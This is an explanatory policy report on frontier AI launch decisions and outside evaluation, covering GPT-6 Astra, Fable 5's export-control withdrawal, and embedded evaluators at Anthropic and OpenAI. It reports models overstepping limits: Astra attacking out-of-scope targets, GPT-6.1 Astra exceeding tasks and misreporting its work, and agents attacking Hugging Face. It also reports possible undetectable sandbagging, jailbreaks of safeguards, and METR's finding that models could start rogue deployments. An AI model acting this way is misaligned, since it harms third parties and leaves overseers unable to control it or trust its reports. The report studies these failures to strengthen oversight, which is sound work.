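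| Choosing who gets access | The developer, from what it learns about applicants | Usually no outsider, though US officials have intervened |
| Accepting the remaining risk | The developer's safety staff | The developer's own leaders |

Outside checks focus mostly on capability and safeguards, which can be measured. A developer could have both tested well by outsiders and still make a bad release decision, because it alone decides what the results mean for the launch.

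### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the best-documented case. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 newer flaws. Astra still did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two zero-days.

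OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on a real browser and a real operating system, supervising it without giving advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a build of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

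Whether this evidence meets the threshold is debatable. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems without saying how many, and the two expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that finding to avoid the Critical label, but to its credit it chose the label that required more work. Another developer with an equally loose definition could decide the opposite.

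Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, up from 59% for Sol. This test covered only the model's own refusals, and about one prompt in 12 got past them. If a separate filter caught 95% of those and the two layers failed independently, about one prompt in 235 would pass both, but a good jailbreak may defeat both at once. Four private firms attacked the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI, which had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company says it has since put mitigations in place.

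OpenAI then set different levels of access. With the standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for security professionals approved under a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model is the same in both cases, so the risk depends heavily on how well OpenAI itself vets the applicants. The standard safeguards may also stop customers' legitimate work that has nothing to do with security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes.

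OpenAI took the last step internally. Its staff wrote a confidential Safeguards Report, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. Their standard was that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is much harder for a reader to check than the 2024 rule for o1, which set a fixed maximum for OpenAI's own risk score.

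One risk OpenAI accepted is that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI wrote that if Astra secretly tried to do badly on a test, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It released Astra anyway, largely because its own tests showed that Astra respected limits better than Sol.

### What outsiders knew at each date

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | Outside evidence OpenAI had | Outside evidence the public had |
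|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Unclear. It cited "expert assessments" without naming the experts | None |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Presumably much of what it published two days later | None |
| 3 September | It begins a restricted rollout | Results from UK AISI, Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, among others | OpenAI's summaries of those results |
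| 28 September | Astra is on sale | The same, and UK AISI's full report | UK AISI's full report |

On 7 August, tests by governments and safety organisations had still only been promised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, while the company was still carrying out "a new wave of red-teaming". OpenAI may already have had enough evidence, but for two days the public had to rely on the company's word. The White House policy reported in September implies that American agencies tested Astra before the launch, but they do not appear to have published anything about any such tests.

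On launch day, OpenAI's system card included the main finding from UK AISI's warning, although news coverage on 28 September could leave the impression that the warning came three weeks late. In simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The card's summary of the institute's test, however, included no figure for an older model. OpenAI did publish its own comparison, from a test with a planted target that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra later did worse than Sol in UK AISI's supply-chain test. It may have learned in training to avoid one kind of trap without learning to respect limits in general. OpenAI may not have had the institute's comparison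 by 3 September. If it had published one, the launch would probably have gone ahead, but OpenAI would have had to qualify the claim that Astra was "better aligned" than Sol.

Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators, told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time for testing and Astra's outputs often mentioned being tested. OpenAI included this warning in the card.

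### Mythos Preview: selling to a few

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April, when it warned about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model only to selected partners. UK AISI's tests that month supported the warning, but no outside test could show that Anthropic had chosen the right partners.

Two months later Anthropic sold a still more capable model to the public. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June, share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. It also set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic widened access because it had become more confident in its safeguards, not because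 the models had become less dangerous since April.

### Fable 5: a withdrawal the developer did not choose

An unnamed person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Three days after the launch, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

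The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to point out flaws in software and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it tried the same tasks on other models and that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. It also says that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran this comparison in its own defence, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

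Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also flags harmless coding work more often. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models.

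Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the officials behind the order either did not ask their own evaluator first or had a concern that CAISI's tests did not address. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

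### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch OpenAI gave up

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at telling users truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent on hard tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

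All the reported evidence for the decision came from inside OpenAI. Jain said the model had scored worse on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them. Few people will demand proof from a company that gives up a launch, but without the scores outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though UK AISI had caught it attacking targets outside its task, then scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra for what sounds like more of the same fault.

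### Using a secret finding in public

Lutnick gave two public explanations for lifting the controls on Fable 5. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He also cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers could not tell from either phrase what officials had measured or what had changed since 12 June.

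Officials often have a good reason to be vague, because a full account of a jailbreak also tells readers how to use it. But if they keep the finding secret, outsiders can't distinguish a sound decision from a mistake or a political favour, and the developer can't answer the finding properly. As of 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence. Developers' secrecy causes the same difficulty, as with the two unnamed evaluations of GPT-6.1 Astra.

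A short public statement would solve part of the problem. For Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of the executive order, the testers might write: "We tested the release version in May. Without safeguards, it crossed the agreed cyber threshold. With them, ten specialists tried for three weeks and found no general jailbreak." This would hardly help an attacker, but it would tell a hospital that the danger is real and how hard the testers had tried to get past the safeguards. The testers should publish the statement themselves. CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards came from the company whose product CAISI had tested, and it would be more convincing if CAISI had published it, with figures.

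"Crossed the threshold" means little unless someone fixed the threshold in advance. The NSA's is secret, and OpenAI's is public but loose. For jailbreaks there was no agreed standard at all in June. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
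- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the Commerce Department could have published its score and kept the technique secret, and Anthropic could have disputed the score. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. Government testers should help too, since otherwise the companies will decide among themselves which failures count as serious.

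Some disputes would remain. For those, it would help to have a reviewer who was cleared to read the secret evidence, and who had no part in the test or the decision, state publicly whether the evidence supports the decision. The federally funded research centres that Mingyan Liu proposes as assessors could supply such reviewers. In June a reviewer could have compared Amazon's report with Anthropic's results on other models, probably within days. The public would still have to trust the reviewer without seeing the evidence, so the choice of reviewer would matter a great deal. Such a review would be too slow and expensive for every launch, but a short statement and a fixed threshold could be routine.

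### Who should have the last word?

The developer knows the model best. It can see the model's full reasoning and the rules behind the safeguards, and it can widen access gradually, as OpenAI did with Astra. The government's June order was much cruder. It came with no written explanation and cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that no developer could launch anything if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model.

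Developers have also held back without being ordered to, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. In addition, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and kept its larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest and public safety both favored restraint. The two conflict when a model works well for customers but endangers other people. Mythos Preview was closer to that case, and Anthropic did limit it.

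But a company's restraint depends on a policy it can rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change has some merit, because if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may end up with the careless company's model and be no safer. But every developer can say this about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The exception also applies when competitors are close, so the pledge gives the public little protection when a company is under the most pressure to cut its safety work short.

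Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It seems better to let the developer decide in ordinary cases and give a public body the power to stop a launch on stated grounds. That body would need its own evidence before launch day. With Astra, the most troubling known result from an outside tester came from a British institute that had no authority over OpenAI.

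## How much can outside evaluators see inside a company?

Most outside evaluators can test a model but see very little of the company that built it. Since October 2026, a few have seen more. Six people from METR have access inside Anthropic close to that of the company's own risk assessors, and in November OpenAI agreed to narrower arrangements with four organisations, including METR. These evaluators want to learn things they can't find out by sending requests to a model, such as why it misbehaves and whether its developer already knew about the problem.

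### What each kind of access can establish

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model requests and read its answers. They wanted auditors to have "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to the material around it, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

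One argument for white-box access is that there are too many possible requests to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different requests of only 20 tokens, so an evaluator who sees only the answers has to guess which requests cause failures. With white-box access, she can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in the request would affect the answer, and use them to guide her search.

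Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, claims that Heron always tells users when it has failed at a task. An evaluator with the public interface can give Heron impossible tasks and count how often it falsely reports success, and a single false report refutes the claim. If she finds none, she still knows little about the tasks she didn't try, and she can't tell whether Heron produced no false reports or a filter caught them. Testing a reduced-safeguard version of Heron without the filter would show which is true.

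Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works on a problem, help evaluators tell a mistake from a lie. If Heron tells a user that a program ran when it crashed, the trace may show whether Heron overlooked the crash or noted it before giving the false report. Developers often show customers only a summary, so evaluators need the raw trace. Even the raw trace may leave out the model's real reasons, as researchers suspected with o3.

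Internal documents let the evaluator compare the public claim with what the developer knew. If the developer's own tests showed that Heron lied about 6% of its failures, the claim is false and needs no further testing. But the developer may choose which documents she sees, and staff may never have written down the worst findings.

An evaluator who has the weights can study the model's internal activity or train it further. Extra training can bring out abilities that prompting would not, so it is a more demanding test of what a thief could do with a stolen model. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, wanted to fine-tune GPT-4 in this way. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the center wrote that it would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risks.

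Checkpoints help evaluators work out when in training a behaviour appeared. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as launch candidates. This access can still be limited, because a company can let evaluators query a checkpoint without giving them its weights.

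Training data and logs can explain where a behaviour came from. For example, they might show that an automatic grader kept rewarding Heron for claiming success. Logs of employees' everyday work with Heron are also valuable because they record what the model did when there was no test for it to recognise.

Staff can tell evaluators things that no record contains. For instance, a researcher might mention that her team dropped a test because Heron kept failing it. Interviews are weak evidence, because people forget things and protect their employers, but an evaluator can use what staff say to decide which records to ask for.

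This access makes it easier for secrets to leak. To limit this risk, Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work on the company's premises or through restricted tools, with legal duties of confidentiality. The embedded arrangements of 2026 closely resemble this proposal.

### From reviewing models to reviewing companies

METR began by testing models. It described its early pre-release work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "informal" and said evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access.

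In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review the argument in the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. METR used unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees, as well as its own measurements of the length of tasks Claude models can complete. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on evidence the public couldn't see, and it broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

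METR got all of its non-public evidence through Anthropic. It could spot a weak argument in the report, but would have had trouble noticing if the company had left out a document. This kind of review works reasonably well as long as the company and its staff answer honestly, and there is no sign that they didn't. It would be a less reliable basis for a decision if the risk were high and an Anthropic launch depended on the result.

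METR later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI systems could take over building better AI. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft was probably the most useful, because METR could see what Anthropic's own reviewers had objected to and check whether the final report dealt with their objections.

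METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, widened the subject to four companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied what newly trained models could get away with inside those companies before outsiders know the models exist. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. David Rein, who played the role of an attacker inside Anthropic, found several weaknesses that a model could exploit.

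METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing finished products, because whether a model can run unnoticed depends on what its agents have permission to do, how much computing power they can start without approval, and whether anybody reads the alerts. These differ between companies and may change within a week. The conclusion is about what models could do, which is much weaker evidence than catching one doing it. An attacker's search can prove that weaknesses exist, but not that it has found them all.

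In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed on the premises. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, which evaluators could do if they still had access months later.

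### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had already shaken confidence in OpenAI's control of its models.

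Altman's phrase "employee-like access" is vague because an engineer who trains models, a lawyer and a salesperson at the same company have access to very different things. Anthropic made its own version more precise on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. Naming those teams makes the promise easier to check, since METR can ask what access they have and compare it with its own. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

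CNA lists three things that stay off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. (UA.News, summarising TechCrunch, describes them as things Anthropic may remove from METR's published work. They could easily be both.) Each exclusion has an obvious justification, and each leaves a gap:

- Without customer data, METR cannot see for itself how Claude behaves for the people who pay to use it.
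- If Anthropic's lawyers run an inquiry into an incident, the most candid account of it may be privileged.
- A change in architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would matter a great deal to anyone who relies on reading that reasoning.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little stronger than it is, because bank inspectors have legal authority and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The public description of METR's access also comes mostly from Anthropic, and METR did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

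Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, the one on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. The company is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

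### OpenAI's four pilots

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It announced its agreements with assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

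Apollo Research and METR have tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table combines the assessors' descriptions with the accounts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

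| Arrangement | Team and duration | Scope | Systems opened | Talking to staff | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; duration unclear | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
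| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Approved staff. If others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk | Anything OpenAI withholds on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
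| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Checkpoints, recorded attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Other training runs, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; team size unclear | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Only researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | Anything further, unless OpenAI agrees to a request |
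| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it for doing well. This training is worth METR's attention because a model that learns to cheat for rewards may also cheat in later work. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI wants METR to look for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed.

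Transluce's pilot is more modest. Its staff will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests can detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developer wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in more detail than the other announcements do. Staff can use some of Transluce's own tools and evaluations, and have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two organisations intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027.

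Goodfire's role is hardly an outside check. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could still do plenty of good, but it would be a mistake to count Goodfire as a fourth independent evaluator of OpenAI.

### Checking stated claims

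Apollo's pilot is the clearest example of an assessment built around claims, in which the developer commits to specific statements about safety and the evaluator tries to verify or refute each one. OpenAI's four statements, as Mowshowitz quotes them, are that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. "Subversion" here means a model undermining its own or its successors' alignment, or the systems that control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same four points as open questions.

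Each claim needs different evidence. To check the claim about training, Apollo has to examine the data, the rewards, and any changes staff made after seeing bad behaviour. To check the claim about strong tests, it needs models and checkpoints to attack. It needs company records to check what models did during internal use, and the models' raw reasoning to judge whether anyone could detect a plan. An evaluator with only the finished product could work on the claim about strong tests but could say little about the other three.

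The third claim is the easiest to refute, since a single clear case of subversion would disprove it, but it is also the hardest to confirm. Suppose Heron's developer has records of ten million internal sessions, and evaluators read 30,000 of them, picked at random, without finding any subversion. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 clean test runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000. At that rate, Heron could still have attempted subversion in up to 1,000 sessions.

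Evaluators could instead read only the sessions that an automatic monitor has flagged, which is much more efficient if the monitor is good. But if Heron can plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning, the monitor may miss the sessions that matter. The third claim therefore partly depends on the fourth, and Apollo would have to be fairly sure that subversive reasoning is detectable before being much reassured by records with no sign of subversion.

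Stating claims in advance prevents the developer from swapping a failed claim for an easier one without readers noticing, and lets the evaluator explain which missing record kept her from reaching a verdict. Apollo will report the questions it could not assess as well as its conclusions. "Unresolved" is an acceptable result, and probably a common one.

The weakness is that the claims determine what evaluators examine. All four of OpenAI's claims could be true of an agent that carelessly damages a stranger's server while pursuing the task its user set, because that agent hasn't subverted anything. A company could also choose claims that it already expects to pass, though these four are demanding. METR's assignment at OpenAI partly makes up for this, because METR can look for any misaligned behaviour in the run, including kinds that no claim covers.

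### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's November terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, but OpenAI left out Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which he read as a retreat. He was still glad that the pilots were happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to offer them.

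Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the assessments' "very narrow scopes" and said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying the same questions.

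A narrow scope can be reasonable. Apollo's pilot amounts to about 24 person-months of work, compared with the three days or so it reportedly had to test GPT-6 Astra, but six people still can't examine many subjects properly in four months. The risk is that a reader will mistake a good result on one training run for a judgment of the whole company.

The list of approved staff is a more serious limit. Suppose 40 people work on a project, five of them know that a safety test is broken, and the evaluators may speak to eight. Even if the company chose the eight at random, the list would include none of the five about 31% of the time. A company that picks the names itself can do worse than chance without meaning to, by choosing the people who are proudest of their work. One of the five could approach Apollo herself, but Apollo would have to bring OpenAI in before they could discuss anything substantial,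 and a worried employee would want privacy for that conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, but this helps only when they already know whom to ask for.

On 14 October, METR proposed private interviews with staff. The case for keeping these interviews private is strong, because they are most useful when staff contradict the official account. A company can protect its secrets by restricting what evaluators publish, so it doesn't need to know who spoke to them. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already includes such a restriction. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it hears from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

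Von Arx's other complaint was that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. These messages are good evidence because employees wrote them before any evaluator asked questions. If three engineers discussed a failing monitor in August and the September safety report called it reliable, an evaluator who could read their messages could quickly find a problem that might never come up in an interview.

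OpenAI has reasons to hesitate. Internal messages mix safety discussions with product plans, personal matters and details of unreleased research, and companies worry that evaluators could pass this information to a rival. The worry is plausible, since METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff who know that outsiders are reading may also move their frankest conversations elsewhere. A sensible compromise would be to give evaluators access only to the channels in which staff discuss testing, monitoring and incidents, and to let them request specific threads from other channels.

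Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, was the harshest critic. He wrote that Altman's September message now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have reason to be bitter, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows better than most people what outside evaluators needed to see there.

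OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is mostly right about standards, because the industry has no agreed rule on how much an embedded evaluator should see. However, the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document its terms.

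Still, Anthropic had no such rule either when it gave METR what appears to be considerably broader access a month earlier. Part of the difference may come from who is describing the access. Transluce and Apollo have publicly described OpenAI's restrictions, while most of what outsiders know about METR's access at Anthropic comes from Anthropic. METR may still report obstacles there too.

Readers will get some evidence on whether OpenAI deepens the access it gives evaluators. Transluce has promised to publish what further access it requested during its six weeks, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If the broader assessment planned for early 2027 includes the access OpenAI declined the first time, the company's reply to its critics will be much more convincing.

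## Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

In most cases the developer chooses its own evaluators. Philanthropy and the AI companies themselves fund them, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still depend on that developer for access to its next model. The best evidence that such dependence matters comes from a field experiment in India, where pollution auditors reported much more truthfully once factories stopped choosing and paying them.

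### How an honest evaluator can be swayed

Most test results leave room for judgement. Suppose an evaluator gives Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, 200 tasks. Heron clearly breaks its instructions on four of them. On another 16 it does something arguable, such as opening a file that nobody had told it to leave alone. The evaluator could report and defend any misbehaviour rate from 2% to 10%. Several kinds of dependence could lead her to report a figure nearer 2% without noticing their influence.

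An evaluator who relies on a developer's fees hopes the developer will hire her again. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying her the same fee whatever the result does not remove this pressure, because she may still think future work depends on a favourable report. She probably wouldn't falsify a number, but she might spend a day double-checking each case that counts against Heron and no time rechecking the cases she has already excused.

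**Free access and computing credits.** A developer may give evaluators free computing, which is expensive for long tests, as well as access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This dependence may influence what evaluators study more than what they find. A group that wants early access to the next model has reason to propose projects the developer will like.

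The evaluator's employer may also advise the developer or sell its products. If the evaluation brings in $5 million and the sales partnership $100 million, losing the developer as a client would cost the firm $105 million, or 21 times the evaluation fee. The evaluators can be aware of this even if the sales department never contacts them.

An evaluator who used to work for the developer may accept a former colleague's explanation because she remembers him as careful, and she may be right about him. She may still own shares in the company or hope to return. Friendships have a similar effect. METR disclosed in one report that some people on the project had "close personal relationships with AI company staff", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

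A developer can also get a lenient report without influencing any evaluator, by hiring one who is likely to be lenient. If five honest evaluators would put Heron's misbehaviour rate at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, a developer that knows how each tends to judge can hire the one who would report 2%. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms partly to prevent developers from choosing evaluators this way. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are far from standard, and Mother Jones objects that the company could set different terms for each assessor.

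### Four evaluators and their ties

METR comes closest to financial independence. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Donors may spread those commitments over several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but METR can afford to turn down a contract. It took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

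An evaluator's donors can also have a financial interest in its findings. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks is not neutral, since he advised an administration that was in open dispute with Anthropic, but a donor with a large stake in Anthropic would lose money if a METR report damaged the company. METR's rule, as AFP describes it, covers companies and executives and doesn't mention investors. METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing which of its large donors hold shares in AI developers.

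Accenture, a consulting company, has more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Spread evenly, that would be $200 million a year from each, 20 times CAISI's budget. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture in fees.

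Accenture was already in business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with a practice built around Claude and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty reported that Claude could not be trusted with office work, the finding would hurt sales at its parent company, Accenture. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this potential conflict.

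Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this contrast in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. According to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, which a small firm might not be.

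Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce publishes a policy on independence and transparency. The weak point is OpenAI's power to reject Transluce's staff over conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check that visitors won't leak its secrets, but it is a poor judge of whether they are too friendly to it, and it could easily mistake a severe critic for someone with a conflict.

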